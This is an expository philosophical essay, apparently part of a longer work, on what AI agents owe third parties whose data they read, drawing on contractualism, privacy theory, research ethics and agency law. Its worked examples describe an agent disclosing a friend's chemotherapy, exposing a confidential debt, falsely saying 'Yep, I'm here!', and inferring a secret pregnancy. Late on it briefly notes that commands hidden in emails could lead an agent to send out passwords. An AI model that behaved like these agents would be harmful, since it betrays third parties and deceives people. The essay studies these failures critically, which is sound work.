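Contractualism, the moral theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds roughly that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, one compares the burden that the principle puts on the person who objects with the burden that others would bear without it. This test doesn't depend on whether Karim actually agreed to anything.

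Karim has a good reason to reject a principle that lets an agent use anything its user can open, for any purpose the user has. It exposes what he said in confidence, while Ruth would lose only a minute or two if she had to ask him what he can afford. Both of them can also reject a principle that requires an agent to get permission from everyone mentioned in a mailbox before opening it. Under that principle, Karim would need Ruth's permission before his own agent could look for a train ticket in their messages.

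A third, better principle is that an agent may use information for the purpose someone gave it for, or for one they would have expected, and otherwise has to ask or do without. The agent may give Tom's date of birth to the ferry company. Ines shared her calendar to arrange lifts, and silently avoiding a bad weekend for her is close enough to that purpose that she probably couldn't reasonably object. She could object if the agent told the group about her treatment. The agent should have asked Karim about money, and it could have waited for Joan to accept before giving anyone her number.

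Critics complain that contractualism depends entirely on the word "reasonably", since one needs to know how much privacy matters before one can say whose objection is reasonable. People also differ, and Karim might be happy to joke about his debts. Contractualists answer that they look for reasons anyone in Karim's position would have. Almost anyone who has told one friend about a debt collector has reason to keep it from a prospective landlord. This answer seems right for debts and illnesses, but it settles less about Joan's vegan diet, which she has posted about online herself.

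Risk causes a harder problem. Suppose an agent's errand saves its user half an hour, and one errand in 100,000 exposes a secret that ends a third party's friendship. Someone whose agent runs 300 errands a year saves 150 hours. If they also figure in 300 errands a year run by other people's agents, they can expect to lose a friendship this way about once in 333 years. Most people would probably accept that risk in advance for the time saved. But a person who does lose a friendship can object that this is much more serious than losing half an hour, and contractualists don't let small gains to many people add up to outweigh one person's large loss. They disagree about whether to judge a principle before or after anyone knows who will be harmed. Someone without an agent has a stronger complaint either way, because she bears the risk and saves no time.

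Immanuel Kant's ban on treating people merely as means still allows some ways of using them. Ruth does the ferry's captain no wrong when she uses him to cross the water. On a common reading, the ban forbids using people in ways they could not possibly agree to, for instance because they are deceived. This explains what was wrong with Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" to the man who came for a keyboard. He could hardly have agreed to rely on a false statement when he didn't know it was false.

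The ban is less useful for judging the trip. Ruth's agent looked for a cheaper house partly for Karim's sake and moved the date entirely for Ines's, so it treated neither of them merely as a means to a holiday to which both were invited. Yet telling the group about Ines's chemotherapy was the worst thing the agent did. A Kantian can reply that Kant's principle also requires treating people as ends, which includes leaving to Ines the decisions that are properly hers, such as who learns that she is ill. Consent then matters again, though for far fewer uses of information than under a general veto.

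### Privacy as a collective matter

The views so far concern what one person owes another, but Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, argue that privacy is neither an individual choice nor an individual value. They distinguish three ways one person's privacy can depend on other people: through social ties, similarities and differences.

All three are present in Ruth's group. Her mailbox exposes Karim because of a tie, their friendship. The agent could interpret Ines's calendar because of a similarity, since many other patients have had chemotherapy every three weeks. If four of the friends offered to pay the deposit at once and Karim didn't, he would stand out by a difference, without having disclosed anything. Karim can partly protect himself from the first kind of exposure by choosing discreet friends, but Ines can't prevent doctors and computers from learning about her from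 strangers with cancer, none of whom has betrayed her. Barocas and Levy conclude that different dependencies raise different moral concerns and fall under different areas of law. A single rule for all information about third parties would miss these distinctions.

Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that large technology companies use data mainly to learn about populations and the relations among people, and only secondarily about particular individuals. *Democratic Data*, a draft of the article, describes the point of producing data as "to put people into population-based relations with one another". She therefore thinks that proposals to give individuals more control over their data, or to pay them for it, fail to address much of the value and harm that data creates. She wants democratic institutions to govern data. On this view, whether Ruth's tap on "allow" was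 valid matters less than what rules for agents people would make together, given that most of them will be users on some days and third parties on others.

This fits the training of models better than the trip, where the agent sought information about one man's money. A majority of contented users could also vote for convenience at the expense of the few people an agent harms, in which case Karim would have been exposed under a democratic rule.

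But collective rules can still give him a claim. Maryland's law on genetic genealogy, for example, lets a relative sue. Munch and Mainz also suggest that people may owe it to each other to support laws that limit the harm from privacy dependencies, as with other externalities.

### Is an agent only a better memory?

A sceptic might say that using people's information without their consent is ordinary and needs no special explanation. Ruth may remember what her friends have told her, think about it and act on it. Nobody thinks she needs Karim's permission to recall that he is short of money. If she has forgotten, she may look through old messages. Her agent does the same thing faster, so it can't do any wrong that she couldn't have done herself.

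Much of this is true. People have long kept diaries and address books full of facts about their friends. An agent may be the only way for someone with a failing memory to keep remembering who can't eat nuts and whose husband has died. A duty to keep such facts from the agent would make its user a worse friend. Munch and Mainz also mention, without endorsing, the possibility that there are few or no moral limits on reasoning with information one already has. Whether a conclusion alone can wrong someone is a separate dispute.

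The comparison fails first over storage. Ruth's memories are in her head, but the agent's notes may be on a company's computers, where a court, a hacker or a later owner of the company can get at them. Iceland's data protection authority has made roughly this distinction between using information and storing it. The company deCODE genetics uses DNA from around 150,000 Icelanders and a genealogy of the whole country to estimate the genes of volunteers' close relatives who never took part. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* (van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the authority refused to let deCODE link these estimates to hospital records without the relatives' consent. It later permitted a version in which the company would generate the estimates for an analysis, supplemented by medical records, but not store them. The paper reports that even this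 remains controversial. Under the same rule, Ruth's agent could consider Karim's finances while choosing a house for the trip, but could not keep a note on them afterwards.

Forgetting also matters. Karim asked for the loan two years ago, and he may have confided in Ruth partly because friends tend to forget such things. Ruth could search the messages herself, but she would notice that she was going through a friend's troubles to settle the price of a weekend, and she might feel ashamed and stop. An agent has no such check unless someone builds one in.

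Finally, an agent can send the information it stores to other people, which a memory cannot do. When Ruth recalls the debt, she will usually also recall that Karim told her in confidence, and she decides whether to mention it. An agent's note may record the debt without recording that Karim spoke in confidence. The most obvious harm on the trip came from messages the agent sent, first about Ines to the group and then about Karim to the owner. It is fine for Ruth to remember these things, but that doesn't justify telling other people.

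### The Virginia twin survey

Medical and social researchers have had to decide what they owe to people whom their subjects describe. In the summer of 1998, a father opened an envelope addressed to his college-age daughter and found a questionnaire from a twin registry at Virginia Commonwealth University. It contained sensitive questions about her, her twin and him, reportedly including whether he suffered from depression. He complained to the federal office that oversaw research on human subjects, partly because he had never given anyone permission to collect such information about him.

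The daughter presumably knew a good deal about her father's moods, and she was free to think about them and discuss them with a friend. The sceptic's argument applies to this, but not obviously to a research registry that records her answer. Ann Nichols-Casebolt, who chaired one of the university's review boards, drew this distinction in *Are third parties due protection?* (2006). She said that doctors encourage people to know their family's medical history, but that it is very different when a researcher asks one person for information about another.

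The federal office found that the university's review board, the committee that approves research on people, had not properly considered whether family members were subjects too. According to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000), the office also agreed with the father that the survey had violated his privacy. In January 2000 the office suspended all research on human subjects at the university.

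According to the university's own account, VCU (2000), the office lifted the suspension after 20 days, but an outside board had to review each study again before it could resume, and the last restrictions ended in December. Later accounts describe a shutdown that lasted nearly a year. The official reason for the suspension was poor administration of the review board, and the office identified no participant who had been harmed. The case is therefore a weak precedent for the claim that a daughter needs her father's consent to describe him.

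Many researchers feared that regulators would adopt that claim anyway. ASHG warned that consent from every relative would be "enormously cumbersome and prohibitive". Some researchers stopped collecting data about relatives, according to VCU's *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). In the same article, Lenn Murrelle, co-director of the twin registry, pointed out that family histories had been essential in proving that having relatives with breast cancer is a major risk factor for the disease.

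*Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) records that others replied to the father that his daughter's answers were only hearsay. This is a poor defence, since a false entry about depression can hurt a man as much as a true one. Van de Weijer and colleagues reject a similar excuse for genetic estimates, arguing that inaccurate data about an identifiable person deserve the same ethical scrutiny as accurate data.

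The advice that followed did not give a veto to everyone whom a participant described. In 2001 a National Institutes of Health panel recommended counting such a person as a subject only if the researcher collects information that is both private and readily identifiable. The panel thought that "father" without a name usually did not identify anyone. The Virginia board was stricter. Nichols-Casebolt said that if researchers have the participant's name, "mother" identifies a specific person, because the participant has only one.

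A federal advisory committee agreed that a mention doesn't make someone a research subject. NHRPAC's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) recommends that review boards consider how much information a study collects about the third party, how sensitive it is, and whether researchers can record it without revealing who the person is. Boards should also consider how making the third party a subject would affect the original participant. Felice Levine, who co-chaired the group behind this advice, gave the example of domestic violence research, where asking the violent spouse for consent would reveal the study. This is a better argument against giving third parties a veto than the burden of paperwork, because here asking for consent is itself dangerous.

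Even when a relative counts as a subject, a board may waive consent under certain conditions, which van de Weijer and colleagues quote from the current American rules, but Ruth's agent would fall well short of them.

| Condition for waiving consent | The agent's use of Karim's message |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Doubtful, since others may learn of the debt |
| Not practicable without the waiver | Fails, since Ruth could ask him what he can afford |
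| Identifiable information is necessary | Fails, since a price ceiling needs no name |
| No adverse effect on the person's rights and welfare | Doubtful, since he wrote in confidence |
| Further information afterwards, where appropriate | Fails, since nobody told him |

Researchers ask for waivers of consent to pursue medical knowledge that may help everyone, while Ruth can offer only a cheaper weekend. But planning a holiday isn't research and shouldn't need a committee's approval, and the stakes are usually lower. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from a later federal advisory committee, says that researchers must consider risks even to people who are not subjects, but recommends a review only when those risks are greater than minimal. By that standard, an agent could tell a restaurant about Joan's diet without a review once she had accepted the invitation.

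According to ASHG, a review board could satisfy the regulators by recording that it had considered the social, psychological and legal risks to relatives and, after discussion, had decided to waive consent. So someone had to consider the risks to the father before the questionnaire went out, even if nobody asked for his consent. Nobody seems to have considered the risks to Karim before the agent opened his message.

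An explicit refusal should count for more than silence. Van de Weijer and colleagues discuss a method that reconstructs a missing parent's genes from the DNA of the rest of the family. If nobody has contacted the parent, researchers should ask for consent before using the method. If the parent was contacted but didn't reply, a review board should decide whether the relatives' consent is enough. The method should not be used at all if the parent refused or withdrew, and if researchers can't find out why consent is missing, it is safest to assume a refusal. If Karim had told Ruth to keep his messages away from her agent, she could have respected that without asking anyone else for anything. She could still remember the loan and talk about her own part in it, so his refusal wouldn't silence her as Carl's veto would silence Peter.

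Marianne Elliott, who had worked with the federal office, suspected that the father in Virginia was angry mainly because nobody had asked him. She thought most people say yes if researchers ask and keep the answers confidential. Since researchers can't ask everyone about everything, she advised boards to consider whether a reasonable person would want to be asked. Tom would probably find it tiresome to be asked, because he had posted his date of birth for the booking. But most people in Karim's position would want to be asked before software found out about their debts by going through a friend's mail.

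## Can an agent wrong someone merely by drawing a conclusion?

Most of the harm on the weekend by the sea came from messages the agent sent. An agent that works something out and tells nobody is harder to judge. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to book dinner for herself and a friend, Nadia, who shares a calendar with her. The calendar shows a hospital appointment with no details. In recent messages Nadia has turned down a wine tasting, mentioned feeling sick in the mornings and backed out of a skiing holiday. The agent concludes that Nadia is pregnant. She is, but she has told no one. The agent passes over a sushi bar and books an Italian restaurant, without telling Ruth or anyone else why.

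Holder (2020) recounts that the American retailer Target once concluded that a girl was pregnant and estimated her due date, so that it could send her coupons just before she started buying new things. Nadia isn't sent coupons and just has a pleasant dinner. Any complaint she has must be about the conclusion itself, how the agent reached it, or what the agent did with it.

### Can a belief wrong the person it is about?

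Rima Basu's *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) defends the idea that people can wrong each other by what they believe, and not only by what they do as a result. When someone we love believes the worst of us, it can seem fair to ask for an apology for the belief itself. Basu and Schroeder's *Doxastic Wronging* (2018) adds that racist and sexist beliefs seem to be among the wrongs of racism and sexism, in addition to the conduct that follows. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens at a conference dinner, where another diner mistakes you for a waiter as you walk back to your table and demands the water he asked for fifteen minutes ago. Statistics may have supported his assumption, as they would for someone who took Barack Obama for a valet, but many people feel that he owes you more than a judgment based on the odds.

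The intuition is weaker for Nadia, because nobody thinks less of her. Mark Schroeder holds, in Basu's summary, that a belief wrongs someone only when it falsely diminishes them. The conclusion about Nadia is true and doesn't diminish her, so on his view it doesn't wrong her. A belief that Karim still can't pay his debts might wrong him, because he cleared them last year.

Critics object that nobody chooses what to believe. If Nadia had mentioned the nausea and the wine to Ruth over coffee, Ruth might have reached the conclusion without choosing to. Kate Nolfi replies that people do control what goes into their thinking and can train their habits of thought. Teachers do the first when they cover the names on exam papers before marking them. Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff doubt the second, because a long-standing habit may be impossible to change, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible.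 Whoever is right about people, the objection is a poor defence of an agent. Its developer may not be able to prevent every unwanted inference, but can decide which accounts the agent opens for a dinner booking and whether it keeps its conclusions after the task.

The objection about harm is more serious. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* points out that someone who reasons badly deserves criticism but typically has wronged nobody and owes nobody an apology. If even a bad inference wrongs nobody, a true and well-supported one surely doesn't. Simon Keller answers, again as Basu tells it, that other people's beliefs about us affect our reputations, our relationships and the success of our projects. This seems right about Ruth. If she believed that Nadia was pregnant, she would watch what Nadia drank, and the friendship would change a little. But Keller's answer doesn't apply to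 a program that tells nobody, because Nadia has no standing with the program to lose.

Marušić and White (2020), in *How can beliefs wrong*, raise a further difficulty, which they call the redundancy problem. If a belief is morally acceptable whenever the evidence supports it, then moral criticism adds nothing to ordinary criticism of the evidence. Osborne, in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, a reply to Basu, describes an orthodox view of this kind, on which all we owe each other in our thinking is to think responsibly. Marušić and White propose that we can wrong people by treating them as sources of information, like a thermometer, when we should treat them as informants who can tell us things.

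That complaint does fit the dinner. The agent read the signs of Nadia's condition without giving her the chance to say anything. Asking whether she was pregnant would have been worse. A more respectful question is whether there is anything she would rather not eat, because it lets her decide how much to reveal. The complaint doesn't depend on whether the agent believes anything, since Ruth used the agent to bypass her friend.

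### How much evidence should a conclusion need?

Moral encroachment is the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief. It conflicts with evidentialism, which Basu (2021) explains as the view that what a person should believe depends only on the evidence. One can accept moral encroachment without accepting that beliefs can wrong people, and vice versa.

A simple rule for relying on a conclusion gives an idea of how the stakes could matter. Let p be the probability that the conclusion is true, B the benefit of relying on it if it is true, and C the cost of relying on it if it is false. Relying on it is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

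p > C/(B + C)

when B and C are both positive. Choosing a restaurant does about as much good if Nadia is pregnant as it does harm if she isn't, so a probability just over 50% is enough. If a mistake would cost nineteen times as much as being right would gain, the agent needs more than 95%.

An evidentialist can accept this as a rule about action but deny that it applies to belief. That dispute hardly matters for an agent, because its developer can apply the rule to what the agent writes down or acts on, whatever goes on inside it. Current models would probably do badly under a strict version of the rule. The eight models that Qiao and colleagues tested did not reliably drop a sensitive conclusion when a new fact gave the evidence an innocent explanation.

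The rule protects people from mistakes, so it helps Karim more than Nadia. She has no complaint about the strength of the evidence, which pointed to the truth. If she would mind the agent passing on her news even though it is true, then B is negative for a disclosure, and no probability is high enough to justify disclosing it.

### Does inferring a private fact violate privacy?

Arguments about privacy don't need the premise that beliefs can wrong people. In a still-debated 1975 article, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that looking at or listening to someone can violate their right to privacy, but simply knowing something about them does not. She also thought that people can waive the right unintentionally, for instance by leaving a picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it.

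Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, deny that anyone can waive a right by accident. They begin with Radar, an app that the charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. Samaritans did not tell the people it monitored or ask their permission. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch, following an angry public response.

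Rumbold and Wilson argue that waiving a right means giving it up on purpose, so someone who publishes one fact without realising that a second follows from it has not waived any right over the second. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage donations to research and doesn't know that a specialist can detect her rare disorder in it. Brian, a geneticist, detects it and goes to the newspapers. Most people would agree that Brian wrongs her. But the argument also applies to Sherlock Holmes, who meets Annabel at a party and deduces the disorder from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept that he infringes her right merely by making the effort to deduce the disorder, even if he never tells anyone.

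This could make a good deal of ordinary thinking wrongful, so they add limits. A person has no duty to avoid an inference she can't help making. The duty covers only facts she has reason to think the other person wants to keep private. And an infringement may be justified overall, as when someone tells the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her.

An unannounced pregnancy is clearly a protected kind of fact. Ruth could say she couldn't help noticing, but a company that chose to give its agent full access to Nadia's messages can't easily make the same excuse. The agent did use the conclusion for Nadia's benefit, which counts in its favour. However, it could have served her as well without drawing that conclusion, by picking a restaurant with a long menu.

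The main reply comes from Mainz (2022), who defends the Inference Principle in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. It holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, a machine makes the inference. Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with details of his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, and it predicts from the truck that Jones votes Republican, which Jones wanted to keep from him. Mainz sees no violation, because every step was legitimate. He also thinks the opposite view has absurd results. Under that view, if Tim knew he couldn't stop himself from making the inference, he would have to look away when Jones drove home, or put his fingers in his ears.

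This is a strong argument against a duty for neighbours, but a much weaker one against a duty for agents, since a developer can limit what an agent looks for without anyone having to be rude to a neighbour. The Inference Principle also applies only to legitimately obtained information. Mainz concedes that a doctor may have obtained a patient's answers by deception if the doctor asked innocent-sounding questions to reach a conclusion the patient didn't foresee and wouldn't want. Nadia shared her calendar so that Ruth could see when she was free. If it was not legitimate to open the calendar to the agent for every purpose, the principle doesn't cover what the agent inferred from it.

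Mainz adds that a person can communicate consent without intending to. Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, agrees that people can lose a right to privacy through carelessness, but he denies that giving up privacy over some facts means giving it up over everything that can be inferred from them, especially when the inference is sensitive and unpredictable. He argues that someone forfeits the right through negligence only if, among other things, they should have been aware of the risk. The people in Wang and Feamster's study could hardly predict what a language model would infer, so few third parties are negligent in this sense. Nadia's case is less clear, because morning sickness and a refused glass of wine are hints that many friends would understand.

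The agent reasoned roughly that most people with Nadia's pattern of messages and appointments are pregnant, so she probably is too. Such reasoning supports a degree of confidence but perhaps never certainty. Lauritz Munch, who disagrees with Mainz about statistical evidence, argues in *Don't Look* (2021) that it can violate privacy anyway, because the reasons for objecting to snooping, such as the danger that someone will misuse what they learn, may also apply to conclusions that are only very probable. By this argument, it might make little difference whether the agent is 95% sure from Nadia's messages or someone peeks at the scan picture in her handbag. Mainz answers that the person who peeks had no right to the evidence.

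Munch's later account applies more directly to agents. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, proposes that every violation of the right to privacy is a kind of inquiry, which means taking steps to answer a question. He supports this with three cases:

- Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage.
- Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs.
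- Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never uses it.

Barrack and Shoshana violate someone's privacy although neither learns anything, while Sophia, who has only acquired the means, does not. Munch also allows that someone can violate privacy carelessly, by taking steps that could be part of an inquiry without trying to find anything out. An agent can therefore violate privacy in this sense without having beliefs or even curiosity.

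But the account fits disclosure badly. Telling a secret isn't an inquiry, yet Munch's own dissertation lists passing on evidence among the acts philosophers standardly count as violations. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects the account and explains such cases by risk. In the version Munch criticises, people have a right that others not put their privacy at substantial risk. He replies that Shoshana would violate Linda's right even if she reasoned so badly that she had almost no chance of learning anything.

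### From a passing computation to a disclosure

Outsiders can describe what an agent does with a conclusion, whether or not the agent has beliefs. It may compute that Nadia is probably pregnant and then discard the result, store it in a note, let it influence an action, or tell someone. The arguments do not apply equally to all of these stages.

| Argument | Passing computation | Stored note | Steering an action | Disclosure |
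|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu: beliefs can wrong | Only if the agent has beliefs | Also if a person reads the note and believes it | Only if the agent has beliefs | Yes, through the belief of whoever hears it |
| Moral encroachment, as a rule about evidence | Hardly, since nobody relies on the result | Yes, if the note may be false | Yes, more so as the stakes rise | Yes, but strong evidence satisfies it |
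| Rumbold and Wilson: no accidental waiver | Yes, if the agent could have avoided it | Yes | Yes, unless good reasons justify it | Yes |
| Munch: inquiry | Yes, if it is a step towards finding out | Yes, as gathered evidence | Only the inquiry behind the action | Poorly |
| Risk to privacy | Barely, if nothing remains | Yes | If people can guess the reason | Yes |

The case against a passing computation is the weakest. If the agent had a legitimate reason to read the messages, and the result disappears within a second, it is hard to say what Nadia has lost. The agent may even need the conclusion to protect her. If Ruth asks it to tell the group when Nadia is free, it will know to leave out the name of an antenatal clinic only if it recognises that the name would reveal her pregnancy. Searching Nadia's messages to find out whether she is pregnant is different, because the agent is then looking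 for something she has kept to herself.

The case against a stored note is stronger than the case against an unrecorded conclusion, because others may later get hold of the note. Barrack's unwatched footage is a fair comparison, and Iceland's data protection authority made the same distinction in the deCODE case.

A conclusion can do serious harm when an agent acts on it, even if the agent never discloses it. If Ruth were Nadia's manager and Ruth's agent gave an important project to someone else because it had inferred that Nadia was pregnant, Nadia would suffer discrimination even though nobody had mentioned her pregnancy. The Inference Principle doesn't justify this, because it permits the inference but not every use of it.

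Steering can also reveal the secret. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that Nadia is pregnant, and she knows that her agent avoids raw fish 90% of the time for pregnant guests and 10% of the time for other guests. When the agent avoids the sushi bar, her estimate should rise to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If the agent avoided raw fish 60% of the time for other guests, the same choice would raise her estimate only to about 7%. To be considerate without giving hints, an agent therefore has to make the same considerate choices fairly often for people who don't need them.

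Disclosure is the easiest stage to condemn. Telling only Ruth may not be harmless, even though she is the agent's principal and Nadia's friend. Rumbold and Wilson note that people sometimes want to keep a fact from a loved one and wouldn't care if anyone else knew. Nadia might mind less if a stranger knew than if Ruth heard the news from a piece of software.

### A right to reasonable inferences

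Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a legal right that would apply before an inference causes harm. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), they argue that data protection law protects inferences less than any other data, although inferences may now pose the greatest privacy and discrimination risks. European regulators had treated inferences as personal data but left open whether the reasoning behind them was also personal data, and the European Court of Justice had been inconsistent.

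The proposed right covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. The company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for such an inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

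The conclusion about Nadia might pass the test of accuracy, but it would probably fail the others. She shared the calendar for another purpose, and nobody needs to know that a guest is pregnant to book her a table. The right would therefore give her a complaint about a true conclusion, which moral encroachment does not. Using the right would be awkward, because she would first have to learn of the inference, and an explanation sent to Ruth's account would disclose the pregnancy. Companies would do better to justify whole kinds of inference in advance, such as conclusions about guests' health from shared calendars, than to write to every guest.

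### What users accept about themselves

What people find reasonable is partly an empirical question. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and traces each one back to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States each rated about twelve inferences about themselves, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants picked half of their inferences, and the other half were those the tool had scored as most sensitive.

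On the whole, the participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of these were not worth the system's knowing. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated.

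Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and what it was about.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Much like the arguments above, participants' reasons differed between making an inference, keeping it and passing it on. Some wanted inferences to expire when the task ended, and others accepted an inference but wanted to approve each transfer to another company.

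The sample is small and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from a research tool, so ChatGPT may not draw the same ones. A larger sample of users would be no better a guide to what third parties would accept, because these participants had chosen the platform, written the messages and received something in return. The more useful they found an inference, the more comfortable they were with it. One said that help with writing emails mattered more to him than the intrusion on his personal boundaries. Nadia has no such arrangement with the company behind Ruth's agent. To her it is closer to the advertisers and outside tools, which participants trusted much less, and she can't inspect its conclusion or correct it. Participants were least comfortable with inferences about relationships, which often describe a second person as well, but Monteiro and colleagues asked only the users.

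## Who must answer to the third party: the agent, its user or the company?

If Ruth's agent wronged Ines by telling her friends about the chemotherapy, someone owes Ines an explanation, and perhaps an apology or compensation. Ruth gave the agent access to the calendar, but she didn't know it would send that message. The company designed the agent, but nobody there has heard of Ines. The agent may seem most clearly responsible because it wrote the message, but only if software can have obligations to people.

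### Can an AI agent have duties?

On a common view, only persons have duties. To owe Ines silence, something has to understand that she has a claim to it and be able to act for that reason. It also has to be able to answer for a failure by making amends or accepting blame. A dog that bites a postman has broken no duty, though its owner may have. An agent can produce an apology in a second, but the apology costs it nothing, and it has no money to pay Ines with. (If an AI system ever met these conditions, this view would presumably count it as a person.)

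All the duties to Ines then fall on people and organisations. Ruth has to supervise the agent, and the developer must not release a product that predictably gives away secrets. These duties may not cover everything that goes wrong. Ruth could not have predicted the message, nobody at the company decided to send it, and Ruth and the company can blame each other. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Legislators and courts have closed similar gaps by holding people liable for harm from risks they create, even when they were not careless, as many countries do with the owners of dangerous animals.

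Others think an agent can have duties by design. A developer can specify that the agent must not reveal a guest's illness, train it to comply, test whether it does and correct it if it doesn't, without assuming that the agent feels bound. Companies already have legal duties, though they have no conscience apart from those of their staff. If the duties are built into the agent, Ruth can't release it from them when it suits her, and the developer has to state them clearly enough for others to check.

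A company may try to avoid responsibility by blaming its own product. Air Canada did this after a chatbot on its website gave a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about claiming a reduced fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt.

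Agents can have duties even if only persons are answerable, because a design duty says what the agent must do without settling who answers when it does something else. The fairest test for deciding between Ruth and the company is probably who could have prevented the failure. Ruth could have asked to see every message before the agent sent it. Only the company could have run thousands of trial errands and found out beforehand that its agent tends to give people's illnesses as reasons for choosing dates.

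### Secretaries and lawyers

Agency law governs cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, an agent who commits a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence against an outsider is liable even when acting for the principal. The principal is often liable too, for instance if she ordered the act, supervised the agent carelessly, or employs the agent and the act was part of the job.

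Under English law, anyone who receives information and has notice that it is confidential also generally has to keep it confidential, even if they never promised to. This duty closely fits Karim's message about the debt collector. A human secretary who opened it as a letter would owe the duty to Karim, on top of whatever she owed Ruth.

If software replaces the secretary, Karim loses the person who owed him that duty. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent in the legal sense. Karim can still complain to Ruth or to the company. The company's terms of service may limit what Ruth can claim, but they can't bind Karim because he never accepted them.

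Under another rule of agency law, courts generally treat a principal as knowing what her agent knows if it matters to the agent's task. This prevents people from avoiding knowledge by having an employee open their letters. If courts extended the rule to AI agents and Ruth were Nadia's manager, Ruth would count as knowing that Nadia was pregnant, although the agent never told her. This might help Nadia prove discrimination if the agent had steered a project away from her. But Ruth would also count as knowing every relevant conclusion the agent drew from years of mail, which is more knowledge than any human principal has ever had to answer for.

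Lawyers owe their clients exceptional loyalty, but their professional rules also protect outsiders. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person or using methods whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass or burden someone. Lawyers also may not pretend to be neutral when dealing with someone who has no lawyer. But they generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would hurt the client, so they may keep quiet about the highest price the client would pay.

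Under these rules, an agent could refuse to tell the owner of the house what Ruth would pay, but it could not falsely claim that there was a cheaper house down the road. It also could not have told the buyer of a keyboard "Yep, I'm here!" when nobody was there.

AI agents differ from lawyers in a few ways. People tolerate a lawyer's partisanship partly because the other side can hire a lawyer too, and a judge can hear both. Karim isn't an opposing party, and he has nobody to speak for him. If he does have an agent, it may run on the same company's model as Ruth's. A law firm could not normally represent two people with conflicting interests unless both gave informed consent, and nobody asks Ruth and Karim for theirs. A lawyer can also lose her licence for lying, which gives her a reason to resist a client who wants her to lie. An agent has no licence, so its resistance depends on what the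 developer has built in.

### Third parties in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow, gives every instruction a level of authority. Instructions at higher levels override those at lower levels.

| Level | Source of the instruction | On Ruth's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override | Do not answer requests for private information about people |
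| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | A booking app's limit on deposits, say |
| User | Ruth | "Find us a cheap weekend by the sea" |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, which context can override | The tone of the messages |
| No authority | Emails, web pages, attachments and other material the model reads | Karim's message |

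Karim's words have no authority. If his old message ended with "please keep this to yourself", the model would have to treat that as information, not as an instruction. This rule makes sense because criminals hide commands in emails and web pages, and an agent that obeyed those commands might send Ruth's passwords to the criminals. But the rule also gives a friend's request for confidence the same formal status as a thief's command. The friend's request can still count indirectly, because the model should consider the plausible preferences of "stakeholders", who OpenAI says include third parties, when it interprets an instruction.

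The root-level privacy rule protects private individuals more directly. The model must refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even if they can be found on the web. In OpenAI's examples, the model gives out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number, and it refuses to collect the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees.

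The protection is weaker when the user already has the information. In another example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, and the alumni have no say in the decision. OpenAI reasons that rearranging what a user already holds adds little risk, and it wants the model to assume that the user has the right to provide the information.

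Ruth's errand falls between these cases. She asked for a weekend away, and the agent found Karim's message on its own. She didn't request private information about him or paste his message into the conversation. The rule that comes closest to covering this is one on side effects, under which the model should keep them to a minimum and prefer methods that disrupt the user, "as well as non-users", as little as possible.

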